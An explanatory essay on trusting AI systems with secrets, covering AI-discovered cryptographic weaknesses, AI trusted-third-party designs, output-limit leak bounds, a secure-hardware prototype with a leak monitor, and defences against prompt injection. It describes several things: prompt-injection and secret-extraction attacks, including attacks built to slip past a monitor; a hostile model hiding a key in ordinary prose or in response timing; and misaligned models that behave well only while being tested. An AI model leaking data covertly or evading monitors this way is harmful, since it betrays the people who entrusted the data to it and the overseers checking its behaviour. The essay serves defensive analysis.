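# Trusting Advanced AI with Sensitive Secrets: The Claims and the Evidence

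## What does it mean to trust an AI with a secret?

AI models now handle a lot of information that its owners would not show to a stranger, such as medical notes, unpublished code and the terms of a merger. Some researchers want to go further and use an AI as a trusted third party, which would receive private data from several parties and tell them only an agreed result. These are secrets in a fairly strict sense, because disclosing them to the wrong party does harm that nobody can undo by taking the information back. A bank can limit the harm from a leaked card number by cancelling it, but nobody can do the same for an informant's name.

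An AI can also come to hold a secret that nobody gave it. On 5 December 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps web traffic and online banking private. They reported that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

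Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency's text, reprinted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), attributes the new discoveries to disclosures by AI companies. The NSA also briefed its British counterparts. Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

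Outsiders can only estimate how dangerous the secret is. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) warned against confusing a publishable weakness, even a sensational one, with a method that reads live traffic. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

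Anthropic had published similar work in July, along with an account of the research process. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), describes the two published attacks, which the company's Claude Mythos model produced. One was on a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. People decided to publish the July findings and to withhold the December ones, so the December case shows that a model can produce a grave secret but is not evidence that a model can keep one.

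### How a secret reaches a model

Three parts of an AI system matter for what follows: the model's weights, its context and its tools. The weights are the billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. They normally stay fixed while the model is in use, and they are the same in every copy of the model. The context is the material the model is processing during a particular task, such as instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own working notes. Tools are programs the model can operate, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line.

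A model usually gets a secret by seeing it while working. For example, a lawyer pastes in a draft settlement, or an AI assistant with access to a mailbox opens the wrong message. The secret is then in the model's context. It is no longer exposed through the model once the operator discards the context, provided the operator kept no copy or log and the model has not already used a tool to send the secret elsewhere.

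A secret is harder to control once a model has been trained on it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patient records so that it will write better clinical letters. Traces of those records may end up spread across many of the model's weights, and every copy of the weights would include them. They might then appear in the model's responses to any user. Because the traces aren't in one place that can be deleted, the sure way to remove them is to train the model again without the records.

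A model can also find secrets itself, as in December. Discarding the context then does little, because the same weights can produce the same finding for the next person who asks. Destroying the weights might not do much either, because each company found weaknesses independently (they have not specified whether these were the same ones), and they added that "American labs are not the only research labs." The ability to find such secrets therefore needs guarding as much as the text describing them. That would explain two further measures in the Anthropic and OpenAI statement: tighter security around their most capable models, and more safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

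In a similar case reported in June 2026, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems during tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. The official said this took a matter of hours, but cautioned that this did not mean the model could exploit the flaws in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

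Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a Senate hearing on 11 June. He said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. Breaking into a system goes further than finding a flaw in it, and "almost all" is a far larger claim than the official's. Warner was relaying Rudd's account, the official would not be named, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. In both accounts, Mythos found real flaws within hours, which is enough for the argument here. A list of flaws in classified systems is itself a secret, and losing it is arguably worse than losing many of the documents those systems hold.

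The Mythos tests also show that the routes overlap, since the agencies had to let the model examine their systems before it could find anything in them. Other models may also have been able to do this work. In a letter about a separate dispute over access to Anthropic's models, which Finley also covered, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good".

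### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers distinguish between trusted and trustworthy components. A component is trusted if others rely on it, with or without good reason, so that its failure would break the system's protection. It is trustworthy if it will behave as they expect. In a draft textbook on computer security, the computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) argues that misplaced trust creates vulnerabilities, because an attacker who defeats a trusted component may well defeat everything that depends on it.

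The cryptography in the December case is a good example. Banks, browsers and governments relied on it, so it was trusted. According to the two companies, its weaknesses "have always existed", so it was weaker than its users supposed even before people learned about those weaknesses in 2026.

A firm trusts an AI model as soon as it connects the model to its mailbox, which can take less than an afternoon and may happen without the firm noticing that it has extended trust. Making the model trustworthy is a separate task, and so is showing that it is trustworthy. Schneider would deem a system trustworthy only if it does what its users expect, does nothing else, and comes with "some compelling basis to believe that to be so". A model that kept every secret it received could still fail the last condition if nobody could distinguish it from a model that would reveal secrets in a situation it had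 not yet encountered. Much of the dispute about AI and secrets is over this condition. A sceptic can argue that nobody can yet show that current models are not treacherous, without claiming that they are.

Schneider advises keeping trusted parts small and simple, since people can have more confidence in what they understand. Large language models are among the largest and most complex kinds of software. A designer who follows this advice will therefore try to protect secrets as much as possible with simpler mechanisms around the model, rather than relying on the model itself.

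### Four ways to lose a secret

The operator of an AI system, or someone who can get at the hardware, may read a secret shared with it. Whoever runs the computer can ordinarily inspect its memory and keep logs, and an intruder in the data centre may be able to do the same. This can happen however the model behaves, so even a model that never discloses a secret can't protect it from a hostile administrator who controls the machine.

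An outsider may extract the secret from the model. They can ask for it under a pretext, get the model to repeat passages from its training data, or plant instructions in a web page or email that the model will later read, which is called prompt injection. Tools increase the risk, because a model that can send email can send the secret to the attacker as well as reveal it in a reply.

The outsider can sometimes learn a secret without getting it word for word. Schneider gives the example of a program that sets a public value to 1 whenever a private value is 1, and to 0 otherwise. The program never copies the private value, but anyone who reads the public one knows it. Something similar happened to the people keeping the December secret. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, noticed that the NSA's public warning credited AI companies and mentioned no leap in quantum computing.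 He inferred an attack that runs on ordinary computers and named one common family, 256-bit elliptic curves, as the likely target. The companies have not confirmed this. Such inferences can also be wrong: Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, tied the same warning to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which the companies describe as unrelated. Still, a correct guess about where to look would save a rival a lot of searching.

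A model may also reveal a secret without any attacker being involved, by misjudging who is allowed to know it. For example, an assistant that has read a personnel file might draft an email explaining why a meeting has moved, and mention a colleague's diagnosis because that is the reason. The email is accurate and helpful, but the recipient had no right to know the diagnosis. People make this mistake too. Avoiding it requires understanding the relationships between the people involved, which the documents often leave out.

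Finally, the model may disclose or use the secret for its own ends. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean the pursuit of aims that neither developers nor users intend, and AI agents have already taken actions that nobody authorised. A model could also misuse a secret without leaking it. For example, it could exploit a vulnerability it knew of in a classified network, or, while mediating between two companies, bias its advice based on what one of them had confided.

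### Which evidence bears on which loss

Engineers use "assurance" to mean the grounds for confidence in a system. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* defines it as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. Evidence that a system will not fail in one way can be useless for judging whether it will fail in another. For an AI that holds secrets, the evidence comes from its architecture (how its builders have constructed and confined it), testing (how it behaves when people try it out before deployment), and its track record in use.

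Architecture helps most against the operator and the hardware attacker, for instance through chips that encrypt a program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. It also limits what an outsider or a misaligned model can achieve, since a model without a network connection or tools has few ways to send anything out. Schneider describes the extreme case, a computer inside a metal vault whose only electrical link to the outside is its power feed. He notes that such isolation suits situations where there is little pressure to open holes in the boundary and where the traffic across it is limited and carefully prescribed. An assistant that reads and answers email all day is nearly the opposite case. A boundary also does little to prevent misjudgement. If the model may write to a client, it can send a letter that tells the client too much, unless another part of the system checks the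 letter against what the client may learn.

Testing suits that gap well. Testers can write large numbers of cases in which they know who should learn what, and count the mistakes. They can also play the outsider and try to talk the model into revealing the secret. Tests of the model don't show whether a technician with access to the machine could get the secret, though specialists can attack the hardware separately. Even where testing works best, a system that withstands a list of attacks may not withstand an attacker who thinks of others, as Schneider explained long before language models. Testing is weakest when the model has goals of its own, because a sufficiently capable model may recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

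A track record, as Anderson describes it, consists of failure rates, bug reports, breach reports and insurance claims. It is most useful for failures that are fairly common and get noticed, including many misjudgements and the cruder outside attacks. A careful administrator who copies a machine's memory may never appear in it. A misaligned model that has not yet had a worthwhile opportunity to misbehave will have the same clean record as an honest one.

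The December findings are also relevant here. Anthropic and OpenAI fairly described cryptography as a field where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The cryptography that protects the internet had survived such attempts for years, which was good evidence about the human attackers of the time but much weaker evidence about what an unreleased model would find in 2026.

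## Why might an AI keep secrets better than a person?

Suppose two companies want to know whether a merger would be profitable, but the answer depends on figures that neither will show the other. They would normally hire a human trusted third party, such as an accountant, who reads both sets of books and reports only the conclusion. This often works well, but the accountant will still know both companies' secrets if the merger falls through. Bitter competitors or hostile states may not be able to agree on a third party.

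### Computing an answer with nobody in the middle

Cryptographers have looked for ways to do without a trusted third party, such as an accountant. Andrew Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982) presents the classic version of the problem, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth.

In Yao's solution, Alice and Bob each have between one and ten million. Alice publishes a scrambling function that anyone can apply but only she can undo. Bob picks a large random number, scrambles it, shifts the result by an amount that depends on his wealth, and sends it to Alice. She doesn't know how far he shifted it, so she undoes the scrambling for all ten possibilities. One of the ten results is Bob's random number, but she can't tell which. She divides each result by a prime number and keeps the remainder. She leaves the remainders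 unchanged in the positions up to her own wealth, adds one to the rest, and sends Bob the list and the prime. Bob divides his random number by the prime and compares the remainder with the entry in the position that matches his wealth. If they are equal, Alice has at least as much as he does. If they differ by one, he is richer. He learns nothing from the other nine entries, because he never knew the numbers behind them.

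Yao proved that similar protocols exist for any yes-or-no function of two private numbers, and extended the result to larger groups. Cryptographers now call this multi-party computation. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, someone can prove that they know how to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, without showing the colouring. Both tools have mathematical proofs of privacy, though most of these proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve.

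The merger question is much harder to handle this way. The parties have to write the question as an exact calculation, and the amount of data they exchange grows with the size of that calculation. Yao suggested that Alice could sell Bob a house without revealing her tactics if they first numbered every negotiating strategy that either might use, but few people could write such a list. Yao also pointed out that no protocol can stop Alice from acting as though she had a different fortune. An AI intermediary couldn't stop her either if it saw only the number she submitted.

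Proving selected facts doesn't solve this problem. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. The buyer assumes it is a forklift, but it is an elephant. The proof was sound, but the buyer hadn't thought to ask how much water the product drinks. Even a single proven fact can reveal too much. The paper argues that during the Manhattan Project, merely confirming that a controlled chain reaction worked would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

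In principle, the companies could still use cryptography to answer the merger question. A language model is itself a calculation, so they could run one on their books while everything stayed encrypted. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since large models perform billions of operations for each word they produce. The companies would also need another way to judge whether the model's verdict was any good.

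### A model as the third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a more efficient approach. A model would read the private data directly, inside an environment that lets only the agreed answer out. The paper calls this a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME).

The millionaires example shows how this works. The two sides agree on a model, such as Gemma, which anyone can download from Google, and on a prompt that tells it to answer "first" if the first number is bigger than the second and "second" otherwise. They restrict the inputs to whole numbers of a fixed size, which leaves no room for smuggled instructions, and the output to those two words. Each side then submits its number, the model answers, a filter checks that the answer is one of the permitted words, and the system resets.

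Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting such a system:

- **Statelessness.** The model must be unable to memorise or learn from what it reads. It then has nothing to leak afterwards, and can't treat people differently because of earlier dealings with them.
- **Information flow control, with verification.** Fixed rules outside the model govern what goes in and comes out, and the parties can check that the right model, prompt and limits are in force.
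- **A trustworthy and capable model.** The model must be able to do the task and must behave as the parties expect.

They imagine meeting the first two conditions with a model built into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to clear its memory. This is close to the sealed vault that Fred Schneider described as the extreme of isolation. In January 2025 the group considered all three conditions only partly achievable, but a working prototype of a simpler kind, on commercial secure hardware, followed in 2026.

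The proposal makes more sense for questions that are hard to write as formulas. In one of the proposal's examples, academic research groups fear they are working on the same thing. Each submits a list of its current projects, the models compare the lists, and everyone learns only whether they overlap. No formula defines "the same research question", but a language model can make a reasonable judgement. But the scheme depends on honest lists. A group could list a topic it doesn't intend to study to find out whether its rival is working on it.

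In another example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted, and the company doesn't want to expose its code. They agree on a model and a prompt, and give the model read-only access to the code and the database. It may answer only "YES" or "NO", and a "YES" goes to both sides. A human inspector could do the same job, but would leave knowing how the company's systems work.

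Cryptography is still the better tool for small, exact problems. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies counting how many customer age groups they both target. With five age groups, encrypted computation probably takes less computing power than running a language model, and it comes with proofs. The case for the model grows stronger as the data become larger and messier.

The group also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check three-colourings of a thousand small random networks. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised just 14% of the valid colourings. That model is now several generations old, and the prompt forbade it from writing code, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do. The researchers also noticed that models more often succeeded in writing a correct program for the check than in doing the check themselves. That suggests using the model for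 the vague parts of a task and ordinary software for the exact parts.

Shumailov and colleagues describe their guarantees as "heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography. Part of this weakness is permanent, because nobody can prove that a model has judged correctly what is "riskier" without an exact definition of the word. The researchers also assume a trustworthy model and don't show how to get one, apart from vetting it beforehand and monitoring it in use.

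How much this assumption matters depends on whether the parties are more worried about a leak or a wrong judgement. A model that can output only "first" or "second" can't reveal a balance sheet, even if it is untrustworthy, though small leaks can add up over many questions. It can also give the wrong answer, through incompetence, bias or design, and the losing party may never find out. Confinement does almost nothing to prevent this, and in a merger worth billions, a rigged judgement could cost as much as a leak.

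### Testing, auditing and deleting

Bruce Schneier's *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025), written two months after the proposal, explained why an AI might be better than a human in this role. The parties can test a model "a gazillion times" in their own laboratory before relying on it, audit what it does, and then delete it along with everything it learned. His examples of questions for the AI include which of two novels has more sex scenes and which of two business plans is the riskier investment. He called the idea "mostly science fiction today".

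People can test an AI model more thoroughly than they can test a person. A client can check an accountant's references but can't put the accountant through ten thousand mock mergers, and the accountant would remember them if they did. The copy of a model that does the job can have exactly the same weights as the copy that passed the tests. This is a large advantage for measuring accuracy and fairness.

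The other side can test the model too. If both companies have a copy, one of them can spend weeks looking for wording that makes its business plan appear safer than it is. Shumailov and colleagues raise this danger as a reason not to use open models, even though open models are the easiest to verify. Human intermediaries are harder to rehearse against, and they have something to lose. An accountant who leaks a secret can be sued, struck off or shamed in front of colleagues, but if a model leaks one, the parties can at best sue the company that runs it. They therefore have to rely more on testing than they would with a person, who is also restrained by the law and concern for their reputation.

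Auditors can repeat a model's whole decision, or swap only the companies' names and see whether the verdict changes. A person can't decide the same case again with no memory of the first time, so auditing a human decision mostly means reading the file and asking the person to explain. Auditors can't read the reasons for a verdict directly from the billions of numbers inside a model, but repeated runs can reveal a bias that the model's own explanation would leave out.

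An audit needs a record, though, and a full record of the decision contains the secrets. The parties could keep that record, but someone might steal it. They could instead run the audit inside the sealed environment before wiping it, but then they must trust whatever does the auditing. One reader of Schneier's post compared this to finance, where corrupt auditors are a known problem.

The clearest difference is that an AI can sometimes be made to forget a secret, while a person can't forget on request. An accountant who keeps quiet for decades may still unintentionally let one client's figures influence the advice they give another. A model that has not trained on the secret loses it once the operator clears the context, but the parties need evidence that the operator has done so. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, observe that people cannot verifiably forget, but that software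 could keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents it. Some hardware can supply part of the evidence by signing a statement of exactly which program it is running (attestation).

### Selling an idea without giving it away

An intermediary that forgets would also help with Arrow's information paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. A buyer who can't look must guess, perhaps from the average value of similar information in the past. Patents and contracts help, but Arrow thought legal protection could only be partial. It is hard to define where one idea ends and a similar one begins, using an idea tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to their next job.

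Before AI agents were good enough to play a part, *Raziel* (2018), a proposal for private contracts on blockchains, suggested using encrypted computation to value information without disclosing it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) simulated a market in which AI buyers inspected the information instead. Each buyer had a question and a budget, read passages from a pool of 725 research papers, paid for the useful ones and lost all memory of the rest. Buyers that could read before paying got better answers than buyers that saw only titles. The market's own software erased the buyers' memory, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the economic benefit than for the security of the arrangement.

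Stephenson and colleagues apply the idea to inventions in a scheme they call NDAI, a name that combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) and AI. An inventor's agent and an investor's agent meet inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that hides a program's data even from the machine's owner. The inventor's agent reveals everything, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the system releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes the whole session.

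A simple model shows why both sides might want this. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's backing and $400,000 without it. Without protection, the investor could take whatever the inventor reveals, so the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the $400,000, and the investor gets nothing. Inside the TEE, the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor gets $300,000. In general, if the inventor could earn a fraction α of the full value alone, a deal gives them (1 + α)/2 of the full value.

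The hardware might fail, so Stephenson and colleagues also ask how valuable a secret it can safely hold. They suppose that the parties split the secret between machines from different providers, so that *k* providers would have to collude to steal it. If *p* is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* is the penalty for getting caught, the secret is safe up to a value of

*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

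If a theft has a 50% chance of being detected, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to the penalty for stealing it. With three providers, the limit rises to 21 times the penalty. This is encouraging for commercial inventions, but it assumes that the chances of detection are independent and that the thief cares about the penalty. Neither assumption holds for a foreign intelligence service that finds the same flaw in all three machines.

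The agents also make mistakes. Under this scheme, the investor sets a maximum price and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low, so moderate errors in price or disclosure still leave both sides better off on average. But these safeguards can't supply knowledge that an agent never had. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that an AI buyer may lack related information that its human client has. For example, an investor's engineers might know that an essential component is about to go out of production but not have told the agent.

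AI agents also might not use the protection properly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 simulated conversations, and scored how much each revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said the model was not in a TEE, and 0.45 when the prompt said it was, with no check to confirm it. Adding a simulated hardware check that passed made little further difference on average (0.47), although Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed far more and GPT-4o far less. When the check failed, all ten models revealed less, and the average fell to 0.09.

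The reaction to an unsupported claim is the worrying part, because a dishonest operator can make the same claim. The inventor can largely avoid this by checking the hardware before giving the agent anything secret, so that the decision isn't left to the model. Bottazzi and Park ran their test outside a real TEE, partly to save money. They also noted that a real TEE would have hidden the replies they wanted to score, which is again the conflict between auditing and secrecy.

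### Checking promises in confidence

A similar intermediary could check whether people keep their agreements. Many agreements are never made because one side can't monitor the other without seeing too much. Two organisations could jointly appoint an AI auditor and give it a list of questions. It would go through one side's records, ask for anything that seemed missing, and write a report for both. The report would cover how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The operator would then delete the records. A retailer could show that its goods were ethically made without naming its suppliers, and a company could reassure investors without opening its accounts. Rival states might eventually check a treaty this way.

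This auditor would be more useful than one that can say only "YES" or "NO", because it could notice that a company had shown it the wrong database. But a written report could also leak far more secret information. The auditor sees only what people give it, whereas a human inspector can walk into the warehouse and count the boxes, and AI has made convincing false records easy to produce. Today's systems aren't secure or reliable enough for the agreements where confidential monitoring would matter most, so it makes sense to start with disputes where a leak would be embarrassing but not ruinous.

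Better security would also help criminals, who need trustworthy intermediaries too. Members of a price-fixing cartel are always tempted to undercut one another, but they cannot realistically hire a respectable accounting firm to check for cheating. A confidential AI auditor could do it for them, and could help people plotting a coup find out who is really committed. A human accountant who realised what was going on could go to the police, but a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" has no way to report a crime. Designers could add a third permitted answer for suspected crimes, but honest companies would then have to worry about a false alarm bringing investigators to their private records.

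## Can limits on a model's output stop it leaking?

The strongest argument for relying on architecture is that a tight limit on what can leave the enclosure also limits what can leak, whatever the model's aims or capabilities. The parties can calculate the maximum leak before handing over any data, from the number of different answers the model may give and the number of times anyone may ask.

### Counting the bits

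Engineers measure information in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. Telling a friend which of eight boxes holds a prize takes three bits, because three halvings reduce eight boxes to one. A choice from *k* possibilities carries at most log₂(*k*) bits, the number of halvings that reduce *k* to 1.

Suppose a model answers *q* questions and chooses each answer from the same *k* possibilities. The answers can then form *k*^*q* different sequences. The recipient sees one of those sequences, so the answers reveal at most

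log₂(*k*^*q*) = *q* × log₂(*k*) bits.

This derivation holds however the model chooses its answers, so the limit applies even to a hostile model that signals to an accomplice in a prearranged code. The limit also applies to guessing, since *q* answers can multiply an outsider's chance of guessing the secret on the first try by at most *k*^*q*. One yes-or-no answer could double the chance of guessing a random 256-bit encryption key, but the key would still be practically impossible to guess.

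The limit depends on how many different replies the recipient could distinguish, including refusals and error messages. A system that can say "yes", "no" or "I can't answer that" has three possible replies, which raises the limit from 1 bit to 1.58. Silence also counts as a reply. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a landlord who wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the building. A model checks each day's camera recordings and alerts both sides only if it finds severe damage, so no alert means "no". An honest model would reveal very little this way, but a hostile one could send 365 bits in a year, more than enough for an encryption key.

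The permitted format can also have room for much more information than the answer needs. When two companies count how many of five age groups they both target, the true answer is a whole number from 0 to 5, which carries at most 2.6 bits. But the output rule that Shumailov and colleagues suggest for this task allows a "float", a decimal number format that often uses 32 bits. Each company's list is five yes-or-no choices, or five bits. If the filter checked only the format, a hostile model could hide one company's whole list in the digits after the decimal point. A filter that accepted only the six possible counts would prevent this.

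### Repeated questions and longer answers

In the millionaires' problem, the model may answer only "first" or "second" to indicate who is richer, so each answer reveals at most one bit. Each fortune is a 32-bit whole number, from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If Alice can ask repeatedly and lie about her own wealth, she can still find out exactly how much Bob has, even though the model answers every query correctly and does exactly what both sides agreed. She first submits 2,147,483,648, the middle of the range, and the answer reveals which half contains Bob's fortune. She then submits the middle of that half, and so on. After 32 queries, only one number remains.

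Statelessness makes this attack easier, because a model that keeps no record of past queries can't detect that Alice has already asked 31 times. Something outside the model, such as a small program that stores the number of queries but none of the data, has to enforce a limit. The limit should apply to each secret rather than each person, or Alice could split her queries among friends.

Fixing the question in advance is safer still. If Alice and Bob each commit to one number and the system will compare only those two, an honest model gives the same answer every time, so Alice gains nothing by repeating the query. A hostile model could vary its answers to leak another bit each time, but the system can prevent this by storing the first answer and repeating it. Fixing the question also matters in the regulator's audit for unencrypted passwords. One agreed question reveals at most one bit, but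 a regulator who could rewrite the prompt after every answer could slowly reconstruct the company's code.

The right output limit depends on the secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers about a random 256-bit key leave at least 236 bits unknown, so the key is still safe, but ten such answers are enough to identify a takeover price from a thousand possibilities. Some secrets are only one bit long, such as whether a company is for sale or whether a criminal gang contains an informant. If the answer to the agreed question is that bit, limiting the output can't protect it.

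Free text is far less restrictive. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 256-bit key fits in 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. A message packed that tightly would look like nonsense, but a hostile model could instead hide the key in ordinary prose, at one bit per sentence, by choosing between two equally natural wordings in each of 256 sentences. A human reader would probably not notice.

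| Permitted answer | Possibilities | Maximum bits per answer | Answers needed to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| Yes, no or a refusal | 3 | 1.58 | 162 |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 78 |
| Any 32-bit number | about 4.3 billion | 32 | 8 |
| 16 tokens of free text | 100,000^16 | 266 | 1 |

### Routes that the count misses

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program that handles a customer's private data from passing that data to anyone else. Blocking the program's obvious outputs is not enough, because it could encode the data in the bill it sends for its services, or in how heavily it uses the computer, which another program on the same machine can observe. Routes other than the intended output are called side channels.

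The formula covers a side channel only if the designer counts the outcomes it adds. Suppose a model may answer only "yes" or "no", but an observer can distinguish 1,024 different response times. The observer can then distinguish 2,048 outcomes, so each answer can carry 11 bits instead of one. Releasing every answer after the same delay removes this channel if the delay is long enough for the slowest case. Power use and electromagnetic signals are harder to control. Shumailov and colleagues expect that their own proposed system could be attacked through side channels.

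### A prototype that answers in prose

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) present what they call the first working system of this kind. It runs openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on commercial secure hardware. The system replies in free text, so the counting argument gives it little protection. Duddu and He instead train the model to withhold secrets and use a second model to check its replies.

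The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, one party supplies a private document and others ask questions about it. A doctor might ask, for example, whether a patient's symptoms are consistent with stable angina. In the second, several parties submit private lists and learn only which categories they share. Three clinics could learn that they all prescribe anticoagulants and anti-inflammatories without seeing one another's drug lists.

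The third task is searching a private database. The untrusted server might learn what someone is looking for by watching which records the system opens, so the system reads every record in a fixed order, writes a note on anything relevant, and answers from the notes. An observer trying to pick out a relevant record succeeded 63% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 5% of the time with this method. The amount of work grows with the database, and Duddu and He consider it prohibitive above 100,000 records.

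The training works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. An algorithm shifts these numbers, within a fixed limit, in whichever direction makes a leak most likely. The training then adjusts the model to withhold the secret despite the shift, and penalises it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. This mainly stops the model copying secrets word for word. A monitor model reads each reply to catch paraphrases. If the monitor detects a leak, or if the system can't interpret its verdict, a paraphraser rewrites the reply without the sensitive material.

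Duddu and He assume that the server's operator is untrustworthy and that some participants may know how the defence works and send malicious queries. Their attacks included pretending to be a developer debugging the system, asking for the secret in a coded form, and filling the prompt with examples of a model giving secrets away. The table gives the range across three models. Paraphrases of a secret count as leaks, and the task score runs from 0 to 1.

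| Task | Attacks that caused a leak, no defence | After training | With training and monitor | Change in task score with full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Comparing private lists | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% | −0.14 to +0.01 |
| Searching a database | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% | −0.02 to −0.03 |

These large reductions came with a fairly small loss of accuracy, between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points on unrelated tests of general knowledge and common sense. But training alone sometimes increased leaks. When attackers asked one model, gemma-2-9b, to describe or spell out secrets from the database, training raised the share of replies containing them word for word from 61% to 89%. Adding the monitor and paraphraser cut this to 5%.

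A leak rate of 3% is still high for a grave secret. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one leak. Query budgets are therefore as necessary here as in the millionaires' problem.

The true rates may also be higher. Software labelled the sensitive items in advance by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so anything it missed could leak uncounted. A merger's terms or a medical diagnosis might not fit any of those categories. The monitor and the judge that counted paraphrased leaks were both Qwen3-8B models, so they may well have missed the same leaks. Duddu and He also removed questions whose correct answer was sensitive, which made scoring easier but left out the cases where usefulness and secrecy conflict most directly.

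The monitor caught between 75% and 98% of leaks, depending on the task and model. In a separate test, Duddu and He designed queries both to extract the secret and to get past the monitor, and they judged these attacks ineffective after training. Gemma-2-9b on the database task appears to be the one serious exception, with about 30% of attempts still producing a leak that the monitor missed. An attacker who knows about the monitor would aim at this kind of weakness.

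Checking also takes longer than answering. The main model needs two or three seconds for a question about a document, the monitor adds 8.6 seconds, and the paraphraser adds another 29.4 when the monitor raises an alarm. This is still much faster than encrypted computation, for which Duddu and He cite about five minutes per token with a model of similar size. Their system pads each reply to a fixed length so that its timing doesn't reveal the length of the answer. They exclude other side channels in the secure hardware from their threat model and assume its manufacturers are trustworthy.

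### Keeping outsiders' text away from the controls

An email assistant can't be limited to a few fixed answers, because it has to write messages and use tools. It also reads text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. Several designs deal with this by putting limits inside the system, between the part that reads strangers' text and the part that decides what to do.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on his idea in 2025 with a design called CaMeL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model makes the plan, while a quarantined model reads untrusted material and turns it into structured data, such as a list of client names. Fixed security rules determine which tools may use the data, based on its labels.

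Suppose a user asks for a summary of her recent emails about a project to be sent to her manager. Before any email is opened, the privileged model writes the whole plan, which is to fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the manager. If one email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an attacker, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tools and the plan has no step for forwarding the mailbox. The attacker can still use the email to corrupt the summary that the manager receives.

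*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Microsoft design called FIDES, which also labels data with the people who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read anything that draws on both. Before a message goes out, ordinary software checks that every recipient is allowed to read it. This check could stop an assistant from mentioning a colleague's diagnosis to a client, even if the model treated this as acceptable. It could also stop a harmless message that the model wrote after reading a personnel file, because the software can't determine which parts of the file influenced the wording.

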